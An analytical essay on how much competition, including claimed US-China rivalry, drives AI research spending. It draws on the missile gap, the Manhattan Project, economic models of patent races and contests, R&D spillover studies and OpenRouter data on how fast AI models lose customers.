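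We can tell the two causes apart only by considering what the company would do without a rival. It would have the market to itself, the project would be worth at least 117, and the research would go ahead, perhaps later. Now suppose the chance of success is 20%. The project is then worth 93, and a company without rivals would turn it down. But if the research would also protect existing profits worth 20 today from a rival, as in the two-firm game, its total value is 113 and the company should go ahead, but only because it has a rival.

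Rivalry can make an otherwise unprofitable project worth funding only when the profits at risk are larger than the project's shortfall. For example, a project that is worth 50 on its own and protects another 20 in profits would still lose money if it cost more than 70.

### If forecasts fall while rivals keep spending

If expected revenue drives the spending, a company whose revenue forecast falls far enough should cut its research, even if it has plenty of cash and its rivals do not cut theirs. News that a rival has raised its budget should not change that decision unless it makes the company more optimistic about demand.

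That exception complicates the test. A company may see a rival still building data centres, conclude that the rival knows something about future customers, raise its own forecast and keep building. An outsider could distinguish this from a research race only with a forecast that the company wrote before it heard about its rival.

A fair test also needs lower revenue forecasts for the whole market, not just for one company. If OpenAI's customers are moving to Google and Anthropic, OpenAI should spend less and the other two more, and total research spending may not change.

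Lenders may force the cuts before managers decide on them. Free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most of the big American cloud companies, according to a European Central Bank review that Croucher cites, and they have borrowed to fill the gap. Wood expects the boom to end when the industry runs out of willing lenders.

Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it wanted. It also expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned. Cash burn rises when sales disappoint, even if spending stays the same, so the increase doesn't by itself show that OpenAI spends regardless of revenue. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, OpenAI could continue at this rate for nearly three years without new investors, so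 its spending in the next few months will be weak evidence for either view.

The 2027 budgets of the largest companies should be more informative. Analysts expect capital expenditure at the four biggest cloud companies to rise from $723 billion in 2026 to $993 billion in 2027, according to Long Yue, but Wood doubts they will spend that much. If forecasts of AI revenue fall across the market and the companies still spend the full amount, it will be hard to explain the spending by expected revenue, except where earlier contracts oblige them to pay.

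## The case that the race is exaggerated by those it pays

Funders rarely see inside a rival's laboratory. They rely on generals, scientists and company executives to tell them how strong the rival is, and these people often want money for their own research. Some scholars think much of the talk about technology races comes from such people. In their view, the funding is real, but the rival may be weaker than funders believe or may not be racing at all.

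Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI as a race carries its own risks, such as carelessness about safety and a greater chance of conflict. But they wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

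Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He objects to a more specific story, in which the United States and China are racing to build an AI powerful enough to give whichever country has it first a decisive advantage. A 2026 Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based largely on a paper he co-wrote, quotes him calling this story a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling.

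An exaggerated race could become a real one through the security dilemma. If a false rumour about a secret Chinese programme persuaded Congress to fund an American one, officials in Beijing would have a real programme to respond to.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

People can also talk each other into funding a technology without anyone lying. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. He mainly argues that promises turn into requirements.

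An engineer might tell a company that a new membrane could make seawater drinkable at low cost. At first this is only a possibility, and the company can decline without giving a reason. But once the company adds the membrane to its research plan, and universities, suppliers and a ministry add it to theirs, a manager who wants to cancel the project must explain why the company is ignoring something everyone else expects. The promise has become a requirement that somebody has to fund. It also becomes more specific, for example a certain price per litre within five years, and the project keeps its budget while the engineers work towards that target. If they miss it, they can promise something else and begin again.

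An engineer can exaggerate what a new membrane can do without a rival, but a rival makes the project harder to refuse. Even if the manager doubts the engineer, turning the project down looks like accepting defeat once a competitor has publicly promised the same membrane. The competitor may have made its promise only because it heard about the engineer's. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project put American and European officials under similar pressure in the 1980s.

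Van Lente's case studies show how expectations can protect a project, as they did at Akzo, but not how much money expectations bring in or how often they bring in none. Many promising technologies lose their funding in the "valley of death", so a promise doesn't automatically become a requirement.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap". At the JFK Library's forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan said they expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1961, against perhaps a few dozen American ones. A surprise attack might then destroy so many American bombers on the ground that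 the United States could not retaliate in strength.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011, compares the estimates that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
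| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years.

The Air Force had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because it flew the bombers and was building the missiles, and a larger Soviet force justified a larger budget. The best evidence that this mattered is that it still gave much higher figures than the other agencies in September 1961, when intelligence was much better. The estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the current Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force thought the Soviets already had about 50 and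 would have about 250 by mid-1963. The true figure in mid-1963 was 91, which was within the other agencies' range and far below the Air Force's prediction.

Self-interest explains much less of the original mistake. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the range the other agencies accepted. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a memorandum from May 1961, gives the lowest earlier estimate for mid-1961 as 50, from the Army and Navy. These services competed with the Air Force for money and had no reason to inflate its case, yet their estimate was still more than ten times too high.

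Kaplan offers a better explanation for the shared error. Almost everyone in American intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first, and a dozen missiles would have been useless for that. A few years earlier, officials had feared a force of 500 Soviet bombers. When CIA analysts showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many, other analysts concluded that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500. In February 1960 the head of the CIA's missile branch pointed out that nobody had identified a single ICBM launch site, but this did not settle the argument, since the sites might have been hidden.

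The way officials compared the two sides also made the gap look larger. The Arms Control Association notes that they compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. A country that can build 500 missiles but plans to build 50 looks ten times stronger when it is judged by capacity. The Defense Department did not start using the number the Soviets would probably build until January 1960.

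The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the real number mattered less than what Americans believed. The historian Tim Naftali, who spoke at the same forum as Kaplan, says that Khrushchev was hiding his weakness because he feared the Americans would exploit it. If so, a bluff meant to protect the Soviet Union helped the American Air Force argue for more missiles.

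John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. In office, he joked on a secret recording about having helped to spread the myth. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". The Arms Control Association also finds motives hard to determine. People who gain from a mistaken belief may sincerely hold it, and may be slower than others to notice that it is wrong.

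### The German bomb project

The fear behind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was better founded. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, who wrote most of it, was one of several physicists who had fled Europe and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. They weren't exaggerating to win grants. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a large programme, and the Americans did not find out for more than two years.

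By the end of 1945 the United States had spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project, or about $30 billion in 2012 money, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Around 80% of this paid for plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and only 4% for the design laboratory at Los Alamos. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that Germany was never close to a bomb because it never came near to building an industry of this kind, although its scientists understood much of the physics.

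In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and learned that Germany had no atomic bomb project comparable to the American one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August. The American project's monthly spending and staff numbers had peaked around 1944 but fell rapidly only after the autumn of 1945, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

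Fear of a German bomb helped to start the project, but the project could continue without it. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to finish. The government had also already paid for most of the plants, and construction and other plant costs made up 73% of all spending. If a project costs 100 and is worth only 60 to its funder without a rival, the funder should not start it. But suppose the funder believes there is a rival, spends 80 on buildings and then learns there is none. Finishing costs only another 20 and still brings in 60, so it makes sense to carry on even though the whole project was a mistake.

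### Who gains from talk of a race with China

RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) compares the missile gap to current American worries about China, including an "artificial intelligence gap" and even a "cobalt gap". People who warn of an AI gap often have something to gain, as the Air Force did. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that Altman was using the story as a sales pitch.

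Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

Warnings like these may have helped to raise the Pentagon's AI budget request, which more than doubled from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the 2024 request equals only about a quarter of one per cent of the $723 billion that analysts expected the four biggest American cloud companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. If talk of a race with China keeps American AI funded, it must do so mainly by influencing private investors or the rules that companies work under.

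Much of the lobbying concerns rules. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. These changes would lower the cost of developing AI, which could increase research even if the government paid for none of it.

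Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia's position helps its sales, and Anthropic's would hold back some of its competitors. Both companies may be sincere, but the goal of beating China can be used to justify either policy, so each can choose the one that benefits it.

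Critics of race talk have connections of their own. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article names the foundation among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view that AGI could bring lasting dominance. China's actual conduct is a better check on both sides' claims than their connections are.

### What China plans and spends

China's desire to lead in AI is real. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. But according to Transformer, the government's more recent documents are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The "AI+" initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's March 2026 five-year plan does mention AGI, but says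 only that the country will "explore development paths" for it.

China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The American security think tank CNAS (2021) used almost the same comparison to argue that "arms race" is the wrong term for competition in military AI. A missile has one purpose, whereas a country may want AI for its factories and hospitals whatever its rivals are doing. CNAS still thought that military competition in AI brought risks.

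Chinese companies are more ambitious than these documents suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

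American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, though the figures are hard to compare. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba, one of China's biggest cloud companies, said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, about a tenth of what analysts expected each of the four big American cloud companies to spend, on average, in 2026. Wang's claim may have been true of some government budget, but company spending is strong evidence against it.

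China might want to race despite its low spending. American export limits prevent its companies from buying many of the chips they want, and engineers and construction cost less there. Public plans are also weak evidence of a government's intentions. Khrushchev exaggerated the number of missiles he had, and a government that hoped to surprise its rival might understate its interest in AGI.

Physical evidence is harder to fake. Transformer reports that China's government has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's compute, which a state-led AGI programme on the American scale would probably require. Such an effort would involve enormous data centres, power lines and chip purchases, which foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing. The lack of these signs doesn't rule out a smaller secret programme, but it makes it unlikely that China has begun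 a Manhattan Project for AI.

### A rival that is only months behind

People who take the race seriously can answer that results matter more than budgets or plans. In November 2024, DeepSeek previewed a model that reasons step by step before answering, about two months after OpenAI released its first such model. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still only months behind the American ones. The Soviet Union had four launchers in 1961 and could not have fought the war that Americans feared, whereas Chinese developers already have models that people all over the world choose to use.

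This is a good reply to the claim that American companies have no serious Chinese competitors, but a weaker defence of the story about decisive advantage. A company can stay a few months behind the leader by learning from what the leader has published and tried, without a government programme or any plan to overtake. Its cheap models may take customers from OpenAI whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in AGI. This ordinary commercial competition could just as easily reduce American research by lowering the revenue that pays for it, as Christopher Wood of Jefferies predicts.

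A government may also decide that waiting for proof is too risky. Kennedy took this view during the argument about missiles, saying that if the country had to make a mistake, he wanted it to "err on the side of security". Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret AI programme, and that the rival's programme would cost the country $2 trillion if the country had none of its own. The expected loss is $200 billion, so a $100 billion programme that prevents the loss is worth funding, even though the rival's programme probably doesn't exist.

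The argument is sound, but it makes exaggeration more profitable. The government in this example should fund the programme whenever it puts the chance of a secret rival above 5%. Someone who wants the contract only has to raise the official estimate from 3% to 6%, without proving that the rival exists, and hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies can check either number. The $2 trillion is also a guess, and it may well come from people who want the contract.

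Uncertainty is also a reason to pay for better information. If the government could learn the truth for $1 billion and still have time to respond, it would spend the $1 billion every time but the $100 billion only one time in ten. The average cost would be $11 billion instead of $100 billion. Spy planes and satellites provided this kind of information during the missile gap. They would be less useful for AI, because they can reveal how many data centres a rival has but not whether it has a better training method. There might also be no time to respond if the rival were a few months from a decisive breakthrough, so the case for spending first depends heavily on how suddenly one expects progress to come.

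### How long a mistaken belief lasts

In both historical cases the mistake lasted for years. The fear of a missile gap began in late 1957, and most intelligence agencies held it until September 1961. Americans feared a German bomb for nearly two and a half years after Germany had decided not to pursue one on a large scale. Each fear ended when investigators obtained direct evidence, of launch sites in the first case and of German research in the second.

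The spending continued after the fear had gone. Work on the atomic bomb went on at full scale for most of another year, and the missile build-up lasted longer. Early in 1961, according to TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap*, the government planned to build 500 of its new Minuteman missiles. It eventually deployed 1,000, although the Soviet force had turned out to be a small fraction of what officials had feared. This goes against the simple prediction that a budget based on rivalry should fall when the rival proves weak. But Americans still had several other reasons to build missiles, because the Soviet Union remained a hostile nuclear power.

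The Soviet threat also became more real. A later intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 by mid-1964. The American build-up may have encouraged this, which would fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear of a self-fulfilling story. But intelligence analysts had already concluded in the September 1961 estimate that the Soviets were holding back only until they had a better missile, so they might have built most of these launchers anyway.

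The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) warned against making too much of the episode. He argued that the United States later underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them, and that American budgets for strategic weapons fell steeply after their high of 1956 to 1961. More missiles did not mean permanently higher spending, though the false alarm may have kept the total up for a few years and had a much longer effect on what the money bought.

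A mistaken belief about China could have similar effects on AI. Part of the spending would continue for some time after the mistake came to light, because data centres take years to build and developers have signed long contracts for compute. Officials would have less reason to speed up permits or raise the Pentagon's AI budget. But American AI companies also compete with one another, and they can observe those rivals directly. Google can see Anthropic's models and how many customers they attract. That competition, and most of the private money behind it, would continue even if companies learned that China had never been racing towards AGI.

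## How much rivalry adds to research spending, in models and in data

American AI companies compete with one another whatever China is doing, but we can't infer from that how much of their research they would drop without the competition. It could be nearly all of it or only a few per cent. Economists have studied technology races in models, where they can remove a rival, and in data on real companies and countries, where a rival rarely disappears while everything else stays the same.

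### A contest for a prize of 100

Suppose several companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each pays for research, none gets its money back, and a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends 30 out of a total of 40 has a 75% chance. This is called a Tullock contest. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a version of it and adds the risk of a disaster that would ruin every contestant.

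With two contestants, let A spend *x* and B spend *y*. A's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

A should add money as long as one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by more than one unit. It should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

100 × *y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1

B faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount. Replacing *y* with *x* gives 25 / *x* = 1, so each company spends 25 and together they spend 50. With *n* contestants, the same steps give 100(*n* − 1) / *n*² for each company and 100(*n* − 1) / *n* in total.

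| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

In this contest, a company with no rival could win by spending almost nothing, so rivalry accounts for nearly all the spending. This is an extreme case, because the prize exists from the start and research only determines who gets it. A company with no rival that wanted to sell household robots would still have to spend money on research to invent one.

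Spending also rises and falls with the prize. If customers will pay only half as much, the prize falls to 50, and two contestants spend 25 between them instead of 50. If the prize is worthless, they spend nothing. The contest model therefore supports the strong version of the claim only if the prize is something other than sales, such as a government's prestige.

The same equation gives A's best response to any budget *y* that B might choose, which is 10√*y* − *y*. A should spend 21 if B spends 9, 25 if B spends 25, 16 if B spends 64, and nothing if B spends 100. A rumour that B has raised its budget from 9 to 25 would therefore make A spend more, but a rumour that B is spending 64 would make A spend less, because winning would cost too much. People who want money for research therefore have some reason not to exaggerate a rival's budget too much.

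Rivalry also adds less when one side cares more about winning than the other. If the prize is worth 100 to A but only 25 to B, A spends 16 and B spends 4, for a total of 20, compared with 50 when the prize is worth 100 to both.

### Races to be first

Companies in a research race usually have to create the prize themselves, so a rival can affect when it is created as well as who wins it. Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980), and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) built early models of patent races, in which the first company to make a discovery gets all the profit from it. A company's research spending determines its hazard, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it has not done so yet. A laboratory with a hazard of 10% a year takes ten years on average to succeed. If two such laboratories work independently, the first success takes five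 years on average.

Loury assumed that a company pays for its research once, at the start. Lee and Wilde assumed that it pays every year until somebody succeeds. This difference can reverse how a rival affects each company's research budget.

Suppose the discovery is worth 1,000 to the winner, investors require a return of 10% a year, and doubling the hazard quadruples its cost. A hazard of 10% a year costs either 125 at the start or 33 a year. At these costs, a company without a rival would choose a hazard of 10% whether it pays at the start or yearly.

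| | No rival | One equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment at the start** | | |
| Each company pays | 125 | 110 |
| Total | 125 | 220 |
| Average time to discovery | 10 years | 5.3 years |
| **Yearly payments** | | |
| Each company pays per year | 33 | 46 |
| Total per year | 33 | 93 |
| Average time to discovery | 10 years | 4.2 years |

If companies pay for research at the start, a rival makes each laboratory less valuable, because the race may end before the laboratory has produced anything. Each company therefore builds a slightly smaller laboratory than it would without a rival, but the two together still cost more than the one a single company would build. If companies pay every year instead, they stop paying when the race ends, so working faster costs less than the higher yearly bill suggests, and each company spends more than it would without a rival. AI developers pay in both ways,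 because they buy chips and data centres in advance but pay researchers by the month. These models therefore don't settle whether one more competitor would make a particular developer spend more.

With yearly payments, a rival nearly triples annual spending, from 33 to 93. But the project also ends much sooner, so its expected total cost rises only 18%, from 333 to 393. Much of a boom in annual spending could therefore be money that companies would otherwise have spent later.

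Dasgupta and Stiglitz also asked whether companies in a race do too much research. A company that makes a discovery one day before its rival wins the entire prize, while society gets the discovery only one day sooner. Competitors may therefore pay far more for speed than it is worth to society. A monopolist that faces no threat of competition tends to do too little research, because it ignores the benefit to its customers.

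In these early models, each company sets its spending once and can't react to news. Later models, which Fudenberg and Koh survey, let companies watch each other's progress. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985) used such a model to explain why a company that falls far behind may give up.

Suppose companies A and B are each two steps from the finish, and the winner gets 100. Each can take one step a year at a cost of 10, or two steps in a year at a cost of 40. Both should take two steps, because a company that takes only one will lose to a rival that takes two. Each then has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and expects to gain 10 after costs. Together they spend 80.

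Now suppose A is two steps from the finish and B is five. Without a rival, B would spend 50 to win 100. But B needs three years even if it hurries, and A can finish in two without hurrying. B knows this and gives up, so A spends 20 and B spends nothing. Total spending is four times as high in the close race, though the prize is the same.

Real research also depends on luck, so a company that is behind can still win. When Harris and Vickers (1987) added chance to the model, the leader tried harder than the follower, and both tried harder as the gap narrowed. The model implies that a rival that is weeks behind should raise a company's budget more than one that is years behind. Anything that holds a rival back far enough, such as a ban on selling it chips, could eventually slow the leader too.

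### Governments that subsidise research against each other

In 1983 the economists Barbara Spencer and James Brander published a model that explains why governments might pay for research that companies could fund themselves. In the model, two companies in different countries sell to customers in a third country. Each does research to lower its costs, and each government can subsidise its own company before the companies decide how much research to do.

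In a simplified version, each unit of research earns 12 minus the total number of units the two companies carry out, because prices fall as both companies improve. Without subsidies, each company chooses four units and earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. If government A offers a subsidy of 3 per unit, company A expands to six units, and company B cuts back to three because further research is no longer profitable. Country A's profit, after subtracting the subsidy, rises to 6 × (12 − 9) = 18, while country B's falls to 9.

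| Profit after subsidies | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not subsidise** | A gains 16, B gains 16 | A gains 9, B gains 18 |
| **A subsidises** | A gains 18, B gains 9 | A gains 10, B gains 10 |

Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, so both subsidise. Total research rises from eight units to ten, and each country's profit falls from 16 to 10, although customers in the third country get better or cheaper products. A subsidy makes company A's threat to do six units credible. Without the subsidy, company B would not believe company A if it announced this, because four units are best for company A if company B also does four.

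The argument depends on the foreign company responding to a subsidy by doing less research. If it does more instead, the government that paid the subsidy may lose money. The gain also comes entirely from sales, so the motive differs from the one in the security dilemma. A government that subsidises AI to win export customers should lose interest if those customers disappear.

### Business stealing and spillovers

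When companies compete for a prize, whatever one company gains comes at its rivals' expense. This "business stealing" leads companies to do more research than is best for society. Spillovers, the benefits of a company's research to others, have the opposite effect, because a company that can't charge for them does too little research.

A company can learn from a competitor's research and also lose sales because of it, which makes the two effects hard to measure separately. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by comparing American companies by both what they patent and what they sell. A camera maker and a maker of medical scanners may both patent image sensors without sharing any customers, so the scanner maker can learn from the camera maker's research without losing sales. Makers of quartz and mechanical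 watches compete for customers but use different technology, so each is more likely to lose sales because of the other's research than to learn from it.

Companies in a promising field may all expand their research at once, which could look as if they were influencing one another. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others. They concluded that spillovers outweigh business stealing, and that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company doing it.

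Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the work to 2015 and to 1,985 companies. They estimated that another $100 of research capital raises the company's own output by about $14 and the whole economy's by about $58. In their formula, about $3.50 of the company's $14 comes from its own higher productivity, and the other $10 is business taken from rivals. Other companies gain about $54 from what they learn from the research. Without those spillovers, the company's return would be four times society's.

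These figures are rough because the calculation treats all companies as identical in size and in their links to others, and assumes that half of the market value a company loses to a rival's research reflects lost output and the other half lower prices. Business stealing also varies by industry. In the original study, it was largest in pharmaceuticals, perhaps because drug companies develop "me-too" drugs that resemble a competitor's product.

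How much rivalry adds to research spending is a separate question from whether there is too much research, because rivalry could double spending and still leave it below the level that would be best for society. Lucking and colleagues also measured the effect of rivalry more directly, by estimating how a company's research budget changes when its competitors do more research. When competitors' accumulated research was 10% larger, a company spent about 0.5% more on research relative to its sales. (They report 5.4% in the text, but the coefficient of 0.054 in their results implies the smaller number.) If competitors' research doubled, the company would raise its own by about 4%.

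The relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero between 1985 and 1994, but it has grown stronger, and by 2010 to 2015 the response to a 10% increase was about 0.8%. The estimate based on tax incentives comes closest to the no-rival test, because a tax credit can change a competitor's research for reasons unrelated to future customers. That estimate is nearly the same as the main one, though less certain.

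This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim, but it suggests that the effect is usually small. The effect may be even smaller than it looks, because the measure is research divided by sales, which would rise if a company lost customers to a competitor and kept its research budget unchanged. On the other hand, an average over nearly 2,000 companies could hide a few intense races. The companies also had sales and competitors throughout, so the data provide little evidence about a company with no customers, or about what would happen if all its rivals disappeared.

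### How quickly an AI model loses its customers

If AI developers lose business quickly when rivals improve, they have a strong reason to keep spending. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this loss on OpenRouter, the marketplace whose figures Christopher Wood used in his warning about Chinese models. A customer there can switch to another developer's model by changing one line of text.

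They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the marketplace's web pages. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. They combined sales and prices with test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A version's abilities are fixed when the developer releases it, so customers who leave must be responding mainly to the alternatives, the price or the quality of the service.

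Zhang and colleagues counted a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth available at its launch. They measured its share of revenue from the fourth week, to give customers time to adopt it. The typical frontier version lost half of that share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. A year later it had about 4% of it left. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of the marketplace's revenue and fell below 1% a year after its launch, with only one change in price.

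Although a typical frontier version's share of OpenRouter's revenue fell during its first year, versions still on sale at the end of that year earned about as much as before, because the marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold. But OpenRouter grew faster than the biggest developers. If it had grown only as fast as their revenue, a typical version's earnings would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

Zhang and colleagues used older versions as a reference group to find out who took the lost share. They assumed that a version's own appeal stays constant once it is 26 weeks old, as long as its price doesn't change. If these versions lose share together, the alternatives must have become more attractive, and the sales data show which ones gained. By this method, newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's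 own newer versions took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers are more willing to switch between models from the same developer. Price cuts on older versions had almost no effect.

The four-fifths figure is based on 28 versions and depends on the reference group. When the group includes only versions at least a year old, the part attributed to rivals falls to about half. The effect of a single rival release is hard to isolate because new models arrive so often that their effects overlap. A version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21% in the few periods without one.

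How quickly customers left also varied by use. In programming, which makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic, a frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this took about seven months, and in translation its share did not measurably decline. Large companies with long contracts, which are missing from the data, probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

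In the two-firm game, a company's reason to invest depends on how much business a rival could take. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals kept pace would lose share at a rate of about 87% a year. If all developers of proprietary models stopped, each would still lose about 41% a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The difference roughly measures the pressure that proprietary rivals put on one another.

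But the study doesn't measure whether or how this pressure changes any developer's spending. Anthropic's typical frontier release came one week after a rival's, which could reflect racing. It could also be chance, since comparable rival releases came more than once every two weeks for each of the four leading versions the study examined closely.

### Why the study finds too little investment

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little, as long as their rivals' strategies stay the same, even though models lose customers so fast that competition could lead developers to waste a great deal of money on taking business from each other.

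They compare two effects of a better model. Customers gain more than they pay, and rivals lose profit. The developer ignores the customers' extra gain because it can't collect it, and it ignores the rivals' loss too. If the extra gain is larger than the loss, the improvement is worth more to society than to the developer, and developers improve their models too little.

In the study's simplified market, three equal developers each have 27% of the business, and an outside group, assumed to earn no profit, has the other 19%. When one developer improves its model, it draws new customers from the rest of the market in proportion to each share. Its two rivals hold 54 of the remaining 73 percentage points, so about 74% of the new customers come from them. Under the study's assumptions about prices, the rivals' lost profit is also 74% of the gain to customers that the developer doesn't collect.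 A small improvement is therefore worth 17% more to society than to the developer.

The conclusion depends on that outside group. As its share shrank, the ratio of lost profit to uncollected gain rose from 64% before May 2025 to 79% afterwards. If the group disappeared, the ratio would reach 100%, the point at which developers would start to invest too much. With other estimates of prices and profit margins, the ratio ranges from 15% to 89%, still below that point.

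A calculation that holds rivals' strategies fixed leaves out the defining feature of a research race, which is that rivals respond to each other. Suppose firm A spends $1 billion on a better model, and firm B spends another $1 billion to catch up. The calculation includes the profit that A takes from B, but not B's response or any later rounds of spending. If each response mostly restores the previous market shares, the total cost could be much larger than the cost of the original improvement.

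In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues analyse a game in which two developers decide each month whether to release a new model. Rivalry leads them to release more often than a cartel maximising their joint profit would, but less often than a planner who also counts customers' gains would. In one version, where a release costs 0.6% of the developers' annual revenue, the planner releases six times a year and the competitors four.

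The game has no stable outcome of the kind sought when a release costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, so it can't confirm the result in that range. It also counts only the effects on developers and their customers. It leaves out what developers learn from each other, which would strengthen the case for more investment, and any harm AI does to other people, which would weaken it.

### Rivalry between countries

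Data on countries cover much longer periods, but rivalry is harder to measure well. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, used the distribution of power as their measure. They argue that when a few countries hold most of the world's military and economic strength, the others have less reason to compete. When power is more evenly spread, governments worry more about falling behind and become more willing to overrule people at home who oppose a new technology.

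The test covered 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. Its measure of power combines population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, steel production and energy use. When power was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) less concentrated, use of these technologies per person grew 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over 20 years, use would triple at the faster rate and grow 2.3-fold at the slower one.

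Sweden's first railways show how rivalry might raise public spending. The Swedish parliament rejected public funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts to build them failed. When the Crimean War broke out in 1853, Swedish leaders began to worry about their country's security. Supporters of railways compared them to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

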